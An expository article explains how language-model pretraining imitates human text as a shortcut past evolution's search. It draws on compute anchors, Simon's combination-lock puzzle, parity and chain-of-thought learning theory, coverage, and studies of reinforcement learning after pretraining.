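# Imitating human-generated data as a shortcut past evolutionary search

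## What natural selection searched for and what a language model copies

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. It gets most of its general abilities from being trained to imitate what people have written, such as books, web pages and computer code. Those people's own abilities came from a much longer process. Natural selection worked on animals with nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, and human groups then spent thousands of generations developing languages, tools and methods and passing them on. One influential view in AI research is that imitation is a shortcut past that process, a way to get much of what it produced without repeating it.

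Natural selection is a search in the broad sense of trying candidate solutions and keeping those that score better. Nobody has to intend such a search or know what it will find. The behaviour that people wrote down came out of three nested searches of this kind.

### Genomes, lifetimes and culture

Selection on genomes is the slowest and outermost of the three. A genome's score is the number of offspring that survive to reproduce. Selection did not target intelligence, which spread only where cleverer animals left more descendants than their neighbours, despite the extra food their larger brains needed.

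A genome holds far less information than the brain that grows from it. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a study of how much computation advanced AI might require, puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes and the human brain at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The genome is too small to list the strength of every connection. Natural selection found a compact recipe for growing a brain and for how that brain learns. The recipe can still include finished skills. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, gave the example of a zebra. It runs after its mother a few minutes after birth, far too soon to have learned how by practice.

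Learning within a lifetime happens inside this outer process. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay on whether AI abilities might make a sudden leap, Quintin Pope describes the cycle for an animal species. A generation is born, its members together go through many billions of learning steps, and then they die and what they learned is lost. Selection can favour better learners, but the next generation still starts again from its genomes.

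Culture prevents much of that loss. Other people can copy, correct and teach what one person works out, so a human child starts with more than its genes. Culture is also a search, though a less tidy one. People vary their practices, and the variants that work, or merely catch on, spread. A schoolchild can learn in weeks a numeral system that took many centuries to develop. Writing made the results of this search durable, and language models learn mainly from writing.

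### The size of the search

Nobody can measure how much trial and error all this took, but Cotra's study estimates the genetic part. Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, roughly one that could raise world economic growth from about 3 to about 30 per cent a year. One of the study's reference points, the evolution anchor, is the total computation performed in animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans, estimated at about 10^41 FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers.

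Cotra dates the earliest nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra also assumes that an average of 10^21 animals were alive at any moment since then, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that performs 10^4 FLOP per second, for a total of 10^25 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

The 10^41 figure is uncertain, and Cotra says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other. It may be too low because it omits the precursors of neurons and the environment that animals reacted to, which anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would also have to simulate. It may also be far too high as a guide to what engineers would need, because a deliberate search could use smaller populations and much cleaner tests of ability than nature did. The figure is best used as a high estimate of the computation needed to find intelligence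 by search, with several orders of magnitude of doubt in either direction.

Cotra also computed a lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP, the computation a human brain performs in about 32 years (10^9 seconds) at 10^15 FLOP per second. If about 100 billion people have ever lived, all the human thought behind culture comes to no more than about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the evolution anchor. By this rough estimate, nearly all the computation went into the genetic search, and most of it took place in animals about as simple as worms.

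Training runs use far less computation than either total. Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations to train, more than fifty million times as many as the company's first GPT model in 2018. The research institute Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026. The three figures differ by less than a factor of three, which is small compared with the gap between them and either total.

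| What did the computing | FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training of GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10^19 | Bhatia |
| One human brain to age 32 | 10^24 | Cotra |
| Training of GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Bhatia |
| Training of GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | Bhatia |
| All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | Cotra |

The evolution anchor is therefore about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) times larger than the largest runs. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a single run would reach 10^41 in another twenty years, but chips and electricity seem very unlikely to keep up for that long.

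We can't attribute the whole factor of 10^14 to imitation. The evolution anchor assumes that human-designed learning methods are no more efficient than natural selection, but they may well be much more efficient even with no human example to copy. The comparison does show that capable systems exist even though nobody has rerun anything like the evolutionary search.

The same training runs used about a thousand times as much computation as the lifetime anchor, which is based on a single human life. Evolution may explain part of the difference. Cotra suggests that natural selection may have given infants an intuitive grasp of faces, the structure of language and how objects behave. A new neural network has no such inheritance because its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it does, begin as random values.

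### Predicting the next token

Developers first cut text into tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the text so far is "The meal cost 40 dollars and she left a 20 per cent tip, which came to", and the writer's next token was "8". A model that has learned only that a number tends to follow might give "8" a probability of 0.05, while one that can calculate 20 per cent of 40 might give it 0.95.

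The training penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the writer used. The first model incurs a penalty of 3.0 and the second a penalty of 0.05. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly to lower the average penalty, and the cycle repeats on new text. If the model learns to handle percentages, it does so because this makes human writing easier to predict, not because anyone programmed it to.

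Pretraining is this procedure applied to a very large body of mostly human-written text. In the interview with Karpathy, Patel says that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Cotra estimated that the 300 billion tokens used to train the earlier GPT-3 amounted to about 100 human lifetimes of reading, so 15 trillion would be about 5,000 lifetimes. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, in the manner of the documents it learned from.

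Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which means learning to act by copying recorded behaviour, without any score for success. If the writer of the restaurant sentence had miscalculated and written "9", the same penalty would have pushed the model towards "9". The penalty measures agreement with the writer, which is a good guide to the right answer only to the extent that writers tend to be right.

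Reinforcement learning uses a score instead. The system acts, receives a number that reflects how well it did, and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more likely. This makes it a search, like natural selection, though the mechanism is different. Developers now commonly use imitation first and then reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Imitation may therefore account for only part of the 10^27 operations.

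### The shortcut argument

The case for imitation as a shortcut has three premises and a conclusion. The titles in brackets refer to the later sections that test each step.

1. Natural selection and human culture have already carried out a long and costly search, and it found intelligent behaviour. ("How much of the work of evolution and culture reaches the model")
2. Human behaviour, and written text above all, records the results of that search. ("What human-written text leaves out about thinking"; "Methods for recovering unrecorded thought")
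3. A system that learns to predict the record acquires those results, and does so at far lower cost than the search. ("Why copying a solution takes fewer trials than finding it", for the cost; "How much of the work of evolution and culture reaches the model" and "How a model can outperform the people it imitates", for what the system acquires)
4. Therefore developers of AI need not repeat the search. ("How pretraining makes later trial and error feasible"; "Language models as the source of variation in evolutionary algorithms"; "Human examples as a starting point later dropped, from AlphaGo to Minecraft"; "Reinforcement learning on reasoning and its dependence on the pretrained model"; "Training without human data"; "Results that exceed the human record")

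Few people would dispute the first premise, except over how much evolution's search required. The second is only partly true, since textbooks and computer programs contain methods that took generations to develop, but nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a description. The argument depends mostly on the third. The restaurant example gives a reason why prediction should reward real skill, but it does not prove that a model acquires the skill. A model can also lower its penalty by learning shallow regularities of wording, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does each.

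The conclusion has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, a good enough imitator needs no search of its own. On the weak reading, copying replaces only the early part of the search, which takes the most computation, and the search then continues from a much better starting point.

### Pretraining as "our crappy evolution"

Karpathy defends the weak reading. In his October 2025 post *Animals vs Ghosts*, he wrote that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution", and offered pretraining as one candidate solution to what engineers call the cold start problem. A network with billions of parameters needs an enormous amount of information to set them all to useful values. If they start out random, the network acts almost randomly and almost never completes a task, so scoring it on success gives it almost nothing to learn from. Animals avoid this problem because natural selection has set up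 their brains before they are born.

Karpathy goes on to say that AI developers are not going to rerun evolution, but they do have a huge number of internet documents. Every document puts many mild constraints on the network's parameters, since each token favours some settings over others. Together these constraints train the network enough that reinforcement learning does not have to start from scratch. Karpathy concedes that this kind of learning, from a supplied right answer at every step, hardly exists among animals, but justifies it on the practical grounds that the documents are available and the method works.

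The comparison between pretraining and evolution is about the job pretraining does, and implies little about whether the two work alike or produce similar things. Karpathy, who was wary of animal analogies in general, told Patel that AI developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, digital entities that mimic people because they were trained on human data. Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of learning rather than knowledge, and Karpathy partly agreed. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, rejects the basic idea of imitating human data and thinks machines should learn from their own experience, as animals do. Karpathy replied that animals are not a model of learning from scratch, because they are born with so many of their abilities.

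## Why copying a solution takes fewer trials than finding it

Copying a solution can take far fewer trials than searching for one, and the difference is easy to calculate for a simple problem such as opening a combination lock. A lock with 20 dials and ten settings on each has 10^20 combinations. It opens only if all 20 dials are right when someone pulls the handle, and a failed pull doesn't reveal which dials were wrong. A machine that made a billion random guesses a second would need about 3,000 years on average to open it, or half that if it never repeated a guess. Someone who has watched the owner open the lock needs one try.

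The lock is a variant of a puzzle in Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings, which also gives 10^20 combinations.

### Bits per guess and bits per demonstration

Information theory lets us compare the guess with the demonstration in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of ten equally likely settings takes log2(10), or 3.32 bits, so one demonstration of the whole combination supplies 20 × 3.32 = 66.4 bits.

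To find what a blind guess supplies on average, we multiply the information in each outcome by its probability and add the results:

- Success has a probability of 10^-20 and reveals the full 66.4 bits, which contributes 6.64 × 10^-19 bits.
- Failure is almost certain but rules out only one combination in 10^20, which contributes −log2(1 − 10^-20), or about 0.14 × 10^-19 bits.

The total is about 7 × 10^-19 bits per guess. At that rate, a single demonstration is worth about 10^20 guesses.

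Copying a solution and finding it both take the same 66 bits of information. Simon similarly remarked that copying a cell takes exactly as much information as evolving the first one did. Copying takes fewer trials because all the information arrives at once.

The training of language models shows the same contrast in a milder form. Pretraining corrects the model at every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information. As a rough check, it assumes GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters, which can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, and was trained on about 10^13 tokens. That gives a storage capacity of about 3 bits per token.

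Reinforcement learning often gives the model a single pass-or-fail score at the end of an attempt. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Human text of 100,000 tokens would carry about 300,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, and only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the score carries 0.08 bits on average, and at once in a million it carries 0.00002 bits. Much therefore depends on the model's coverage, meaning how much probability it already gives to good answers.

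These figures exaggerate the advantage of imitation, because many of the bits in a text have little to do with skill. A writer might have put "dinner" where the text has "meal", and a model in pretraining has to learn the odds of such choices along with the arithmetic. By contrast, all 66 bits of the lock's combination help to open it, and all the information in a reward concerns success. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* starts from the puzzle that reinforcement learning works well on language models despite the inefficiency these figures imply.

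### When partial progress earns a reward

If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, a searcher can solve one dial at a time. This takes at most ten tries per dial, or 200 in total, and about 110 on average. The first try on a dial now yields 0.47 bits of information, compared with 7 × 10^-19 without the clicks. Simon calculated that clicks would cut the average search for his safe from 5 × 10^19 tries to 500.

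Feedback can also come at intermediate intervals. If the lock confirms each block of five dials, the searcher faces four separate searches of 10^5 combinations each.

| When the lock gives feedback | Most tries a searcher could need |
|---|---|
| After all 20 dials | 10^20 |
| After every 10 dials | 2 × 10^10 |
| After every 5 dials | 400,000 |
| After every 2 dials | 1,000 |
| After every dial | 200 |

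The imitator needs one try in every row, so the number of trials that copying saves depends on how sparse the reward is. Where useful feedback comes at every step, a search may take so few trials that nobody needs a demonstration.

Natural selection lies somewhere between the top and bottom rows. A patch of light-sensitive skin can benefit an animal long before its descendants have eyes, so selection can keep partial solutions and build on them. Simon illustrated this with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Each time they add a part, there is a one per cent chance that a customer's phone call will interrupt them. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. The other builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one, and so loses little work each time. Simon calculated that the first needs about 4,000 times as long per watch.

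Simon did not know whether the safe or the watches were the better model of evolution. He thought the watches greatly understated the benefit of stable partial solutions and the safe might overstate it. Either way, evolution was not a blind search, and the lock's factor of 10^20 is a poor guide to how much AI developers save by not repeating evolution.

### Small mistakes over a long task

So far we have assumed that the imitator copies perfectly, but a real one makes mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how one mistake can lead to others. An imitator learns only from situations the expert got into, so a mistake may put it in a situation that no demonstration covers. For example, a program that learns to drive from a careful driver sees the road only from the middle of the lane, so if it drifts towards the edge, it has no example of how to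 recover.

Suppose an imitator has a one in a thousand chance of making its first mistake at each step and, in the worst case, gets every later step wrong. It makes about 0.2 wrong steps on average in a 20-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so a task ten times as long produces about ninety times as many wrong steps. In general, if the chance of a first mistake at each step is ε and the task has T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is about εT²/2 when εT is small. Ross and Bagnell's bound on the loss also grows with the square of the number of steps.

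Their remedy was to train over several rounds, slowly shifting control from the expert to the learner so that the learner sees the consequences of its own mistakes. This improved performance in a 3D racing game and a version of *Mario Bros.* But the method requires an expert during training, and most people whose writing is in a pretraining corpus aren't available.

Growth with the square of the length would be a serious problem for a language model whose answers run to thousands of tokens. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that the growth is often much slower. They analysed behaviour cloning, which is plain imitation from recordings, with the same kind of logarithmic penalty that pretraining uses. Their argument works best when the imitator applies one rule at every step, as a child does when treating each column the same way in long addition. A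 worked sum with more columns gives more chances to go wrong but also more examples of the rule, and the two effects can cancel out.

Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. After n demonstrations, the imitator's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times

R × log|Π| / n

Here R is the largest total reward the task can give, and |Π| is the number of rules the imitator could have learned. The number of steps, T, does not appear in the guarantee. If the only reward is for a correct final sum, R is 1 however many columns the sum has. If each step earns its own reward, R grows in proportion to T, which is still much slower than T². Foster and colleagues also proved that access to the expert during training can't improve on this guarantee without further assumptions about the rules.

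This result helps less with the lock than with addition. Each dial has its own setting, so learning one doesn't help with the next, and log|Π| grows with the number of dials. The result also assumes that the imitator can represent what the expert does. Text is a fairly favourable case because tokens are discrete, so the imitator can match the writer's choice exactly. A robot that imitates continuous movements is always slightly off, and its errors can grow much faster.

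### Learning from answers and learning from working

Opening one lock only requires memorising one combination. A language model also has to answer questions that nobody has written down, so it must learn rules from examples and apply them to new cases. This can be easier or harder depending on whether the examples include the intermediate steps or only the answers. Theorists often study the difference with a problem called parity.

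Each example in a parity problem is a row of zeros and ones with a label. The label is "odd" if a secret set of positions, the same for every row, holds an odd number of ones, and "even" otherwise. For example, if the rows have eight digits and the secret positions are 1, 4, 6 and 7, the row 10010100 is labelled "odd" because it has ones at three of those positions (1, 4 and 6). The learner sees many labelled rows and then has to label new rows.

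As with the lock, a nearly correct guess is no better than a random one. A learner that has found three of the four secret positions is still right only half the time, because the digit it ignores changes the answer in half the rows. With 64 digits and 32 secret positions, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible sets of positions.

This problem is hard for gradient descent, which needs some small changes to the network to give better results than others. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain that the answers for different secret sets are uncorrelated. Gradient descent therefore pushes the network in almost the same direction whichever set is correct, and a little noise is enough to hide the difference.

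Now suppose each example includes the intermediate steps. In the row above, positions 1 and 4 contain two ones, so the first partial result is "even". Positions 6 and 7 contain a single one, so the second is "odd". An even count plus an odd count gives "odd". Each of these partial results depends on only two earlier values. A row of 64 digits has 2,016 pairs of positions, so a learner needs only a short search to find the pair that determines the first partial result. The partial results help the learner in the same way as the clicks of the faulty lock.

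Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that when the training data includes partial results, a simple recurrent network (an older design that reads one symbol at a time) learns parity in a number of updates that is polynomial in the length of the row. Without partial results, gradient descent on the full data needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the length. The researchers also trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, at the size of Google's 2018 model BERT-base. On 32-digit rows, the network learned easily from examples with partial results, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

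Kim and Suzuki proved an even larger gap for a small transformer, which can learn parity in a single update if it sees the partial results and works from the correct earlier ones at each step. They also tested four versions on 64-digit rows, using 100,000 examples:

- The version that saw only final answers stopped improving almost at once, and its predictions remained useless.
- A second version was marked on every partial result but had to build each one on its own earlier output. It got better at the partial results, but errors accumulated and it never learned to give the final answer.
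- The version that received the correct earlier results during training solved the problem.
- So did a version that built on its own output but had a filter to stop it from continuing when its earlier steps were uninformative.

Pretraining resembles the third version. When a model predicts a token, the text before it is always what the writer wrote, so the model's earlier mistakes don't interfere with learning the later steps.

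Parity is hard only for some learners. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the secret positions from about as many examples as there are digits in a row. Picking one set out of 1.8 × 10^18 takes about 61 bits, and each labelled row supplies up to one, so 64 or so rows should normally be enough. Kim and Suzuki's network failed with 100,000 rows. Unlike someone guessing at the lock, it had more than enough information but could not extract it. Recorded steps can therefore help even when the answers alone contain all the information a learner needs.

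### How the saving grows with the length of the reasoning

Parity is an artificial problem. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a more general one. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate tokens that leads to an answer. In the paper's model, the same rule produces each token from the tokens before it. The rule runs T times, and the last token is the answer. The learner has to predict the answer for new inputs after training on examples that show either the whole chain or only the answer.

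The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the possible rules are. Joshi and colleagues measure this by the VC dimension, D, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The number of examples can grow in proportion to D × T when the learner sees only the final answers, where T is the number of steps in the chain. It grows no faster than D × log T when the learner sees the whole chain. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 multiplies D × T by 100 but D × log T by only 3.

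A visible chain of T steps gives the learner T examples of the rule being applied. When the chain is hidden, the learner has to consider every chain that could have led to the answer, and with two possible tokens at each step there may be as many as 2^T.

Seeing the chain does not always reduce the number of examples needed. If the rule comes from a finite list of N candidates, a number of examples proportional to log N is enough with or without the chain. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the biggest advantage of seeing the chain may be in computation. In one of their examples, the rule multiplies each of the last d digits by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold. A standard technique called linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time when the chain is visible, but no polynomial-time method can learn the task when it is hidden, assuming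 that certain problems, such as inverting the RSA encryption function, are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Wies and colleagues had already shown that a network can efficiently learn any calculation a computer can do in polynomial time, if the calculation is broken down into simple logic gates and the training examples show the output of every gate. Those examples have to record a great many intermediate steps, and the researchers left open whether far fewer would give a similar advantage.

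Theorists are still working out how the chain's length affects learning. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) examines how many examples a learner needs with and without the chain, and *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) examines how many mistakes it makes when examples arrive one at a time. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses a stricter standard, which counts a single wrong token anywhere in the chain as failure.

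### What a demonstration has to provide

Copying reduces the number of trials only if someone has already solved the problem. Otherwise, the learner has no solution to imitate, although they may still be able to reuse methods from similar problems. Simon counted such reuse as one of the two main ways people avoid blind search, the other being feedback on the paths they try.

The learner also has to be able to read the demonstration. A film that shows only the owner's back contains none of the 66 bits, and a list of settings in an unknown code doesn't help a learner who can't decode it. Even a clear view may not be enough for a robot, which has different hands from the person turning the dials and must work out which of its own movements would have the same effect.

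Finally, the demonstration has to show the steps that produce the answer. A learner that relies on gradient descent may learn nothing from a million rows with correct parity labels, even though each row records a correct solution. Human writing can omit such steps too, since people often publish a result without the reasoning that led to it.

A demonstration with gaps or errors can still remove most of the search. If a record of the lock leaves out five of the 20 settings, 10^5 combinations remain. If it gives all 20 but one unknown setting is wrong, there are 20 × 9 = 180 single changes to try. With two wrong settings, there are 15,390 possible corrections. An imitator that only copies would repeat the wrong settings. To correct them, it has to pull the handle and try something else when the handle sticks, which is practical with 180 possibilities but not with 10^20.

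## How pretraining makes later trial and error feasible

Suppose an imitator has learned the lock's combination imperfectly and sets each of the 20 dials correctly with probability 0.5. It will get all 20 right about once in a million tries. If the probability is 0.9 per dial, it needs only about eight tries on average. Copying alone doesn't open the lock reliably at either level of accuracy, but it makes trial and error practical, whereas a blind guesser would need 10^20 tries.

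| Chance of getting each step right | Average tries for 20 steps | Average tries for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (blind guessing) | 10^20 | 10^200 |
| 0.5 | 1 million | 10^60 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1.4 billion |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 7.5 |

The average number of tries needed is one divided by the model's coverage, which here is the probability it gives to the whole correct combination. Longer tasks need better imitation, because a model that is right nine times in ten at each step has good coverage of a 20-step answer but very poor coverage of a 200-step one.

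### Measuring coverage

The simplest way to combine a model with trial and error is best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates N answers and a checker picks the best. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied when this works. They define a model's coverage profile as

Cov_N = the probability that (probability of the answer in the data) / (probability of the answer under the model) ≥ N

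Cov_N is the share of answers, drawn at random from the data, that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data, so a low value means good coverage. If the data consist of good answers, an answer that is N times less likely under the model takes about N times as many samples to find. Chen and colleagues proved that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed.

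Cross-entropy, the average training penalty, is a less reliable guide. For example, the data might contain one correct combination for each lock in a large collection of 20-dial locks. Model A has a 0.9 chance of setting each dial correctly on 90 per cent of the locks and a 0.5 chance on the rest. Model B has a 0.85 chance per dial on every lock.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalty per combination | 3.28 | 3.25 |
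| Cov_N at N = 10 | 10% | 100% |
| Locks opened within 10 tries | 65% | 33% |
| Cov_N at N = 100 | 10% | 0% |
| Locks opened within 100 tries | 90% | 98% |

The penalties are nearly equal, yet model A is much better with ten tries and model B is better with a hundred. Chen and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they trained models on a problem about paths through a graph. During training, the gap between model and data, as measured by the average penalty, kept shrinking, but coverage sometimes got worse.

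Pretraining minimises the average penalty and does not directly optimise coverage. Chen and colleagues nevertheless proved that it tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the penalty does. This is because the penalty, −ln p, is logarithmic. Making a training example 1,000 times too unlikely adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the penalty for that example. A model that did this often would fit the data much worse than one with good coverage, so training would not settle on it.

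The average penalty can also stay high for reasons that matter little to coverage. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is of a rare kind, and a training set of 1,000 examples happens to contain none. A simple model may then give that kind a probability of zero, which makes its expected penalty on new data infinite even though it fails to cover only one answer in 10,000. Long answers can also raise the penalty, because small errors at every token add up. For one simple class of models, the researchers proved that the excess penalty can grow in proportion to answer length, while their bound on the coverage profile hardly depends on length.

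These guarantees apply to the model that best fits the training data. Ordinary gradient descent may not find that model, and in some cases the coverage of the model it does find gets worse as answers get longer. Rescaling each update removes this dependence on length, at least in the simple models that Chen and colleagues analysed.

More importantly, the theory is limited by its assumption that the data already contain good answers. If only one answer in ten in the data is correct, a model that copies the data perfectly still needs about ten samples to find a correct one. If the data contain no correct answers, Chen and colleagues see little hope that pretraining will provide coverage of them.

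### Generating answers and scoring them

In trial and error, the model has to generate each answer and something has to score it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) showed in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that the number of answers the model must generate depends on coverage, but the number of scores need not if the learner chooses carefully which answers to submit. This could matter a great deal where a human expert or a slow experiment provides the score.

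The amount of generation can't be reduced in the same way. Foster and colleagues proved that any algorithm that obtains answers by sampling from the model must draw at least about as many samples as the factor by which the base model underrates the best answers. This minimum is capped at a level that depends on how far training may move the model from its starting point. For the lock with a 0.5 chance per dial, the factor is about a million. A clever searcher might pull the handle only a few times, but would still have to generate about a million combinations. Coverage therefore sets a lower bound on running time but not on the amount of reward data.

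This bound applies to searches over whole answers. Under further assumptions, a learner that explores one step at a time needs good coverage only of each step. The same imitator assigns the right setting of each dial half the probability it should. The learner can easily make up that factor of two if it can detect whether a partial combination is promising, just as a lock is easier to open if each dial clicks at the right setting. Foster and colleagues proved their results for a simplified model, similar to a language model in which training changes only the last layer.

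### How a few successes multiply

Unlike best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning changes the model so that later samples succeed more often. In a common method called GRPO, the model generates a group of answers to each question and a program scores them, for example giving 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A score that a program can compute like this is called a verifiable reward. GRPO then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

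If each imitator makes its attempts in groups of eight, the one with a 0.9 chance of setting each dial correctly would open the lock at least once in about 65 per cent of groups. The one with a 0.5 chance would do so in about one group in 130,000, so almost all of its training would be wasted.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, used the parity problem to show how quickly a model can build on rare successes. They trained small transformers on rows of 50 digits. A quarter of the examples showed the partial results, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than ten million examples, the model's most likely response was still a guess.

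But the model had learned from the worked examples. When sampled at random, about a quarter of its responses went through the steps and reached the right answer. The other three quarters were guesses, which were right half the time. Reinforcement learning favours the worked responses because they succeed twice as often.

In an idealised case, each round of training keeps only the correct responses and teaches the model to imitate them. The ratio of worked responses to guesses then doubles every round, from 1:3 to 2:3, 4:3 and 8:3. Even if only one example in a thousand had shown its working, the two kinds of response would be about equally common after ten rounds. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100 per cent almost as soon as reinforcement learning began. For a simpler type of model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the method works efficiently unless worked examples become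 exponentially rare as the rows get longer.

Reinforcement learning needed far fewer examples than pretraining, but it depended on what the model had already learned in pretraining. When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning too early, the model's responses grew longer, but it still sometimes failed to learn parity.

### Starting reinforcement learning early in pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how much imitation a real language model needs before it can learn by trial and error. They pretrained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality maths text. They saved copies at intervals and applied reinforcement learning directly to each one. During reinforcement learning, the reward depended on the final answer and its format, and the model was given no worked solutions.

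After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model correctly answered about 2 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18 per cent. Even at a 2 per cent success rate, training had some correct answers to reinforce because the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question. If every question were equally hard, about half of these groups of 32 would contain at least one correct answer.

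The 18 per cent comes from a favourable run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve while others that differed only in their random seed succeeded. In one such pair, the training reward rose almost identically in both runs, so the failure could not be detected from the reward. By 10 billion tokens the problem had disappeared, and direct reinforcement learning matched the usual recipe of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning is further imitation, here of worked solutions to similar problems.

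Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on MATH, a collection of competition problems, where it stayed behind the usual recipe. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They pretrained a model with four billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain from reinforcement learning was no larger.
- They kept the original size and added 10 billion tokens of maths and reasoning text. The gain from reinforcement learning became much larger.

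The larger model needed about four times as much pretraining computation, while the extra text increased computation by only a fifth. However, more than a tenth of the extra text was solutions to MATH-style problems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that demonstrations close to the task help, but weaker evidence that maths text in general helps more than model size.

Generating more answers to each question did not make up for a weak start. In a separate test on easy and hard GSM8K-style questions, final accuracy was similar with groups of 64 answers and groups of five, but the smaller groups usually needed less computation.

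Bansal and colleagues also examined what reinforcement learning changes, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k flat or lower for large k, it has only made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already find. Researchers call this sharpening. If pass@k for large k rises as well, they call it expansion.

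Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning produced sharpening, raising pass@1 but slightly lowering pass@32. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised both. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so the model had little left to discover through reinforcement learning.

Thirty-two samples are too few to prove that a model couldn't already solve a problem. A model with a one in a thousand chance of solving it has a pass@32 of only 3 per cent, so training could raise that figure a great deal without giving the model any new ability. The result doesn't settle the wider dispute over sharpening. A later section covers that dispute and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers skipped supervised fine-tuning.

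Imitation can also widen coverage if the demonstrations are varied. Fine-tuning on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, gave the model better pass@8 and pass@32 scores than direct reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on one solution per problem did not.

### Chess models and the return on reinforcement learning

Bansal and colleagues used two model sizes. To vary size and pretraining much more widely, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, because small models can play it reasonably well and a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. The full dataset contained 54 billion tokens, with four per move.

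The researchers then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations of a position before choosing a move. A pretrained model generated these continuations, and a chess engine or similar checker picked the best one as the answer to copy. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. They ran this stage on four of the model sizes, covering 36 combinations of size and amount of pretraining.

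Models that predicted human moves better also solved puzzles better after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the pretraining penalty and the later score had a strength of 0.93 with the least reinforcement learning computation and 0.99 with the most. A strength of 1 would mean that ranking the models from lowest to highest penalty also ranked them exactly from best to worst score.

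Pretraining also affected how fast the models improved. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation added a roughly constant amount to the success rate, and this amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. It rose about linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, so going from 500 million tokens to 5 billion would increase it about as much as going from 5 billion to 50 billion. Model size had a smaller effect.

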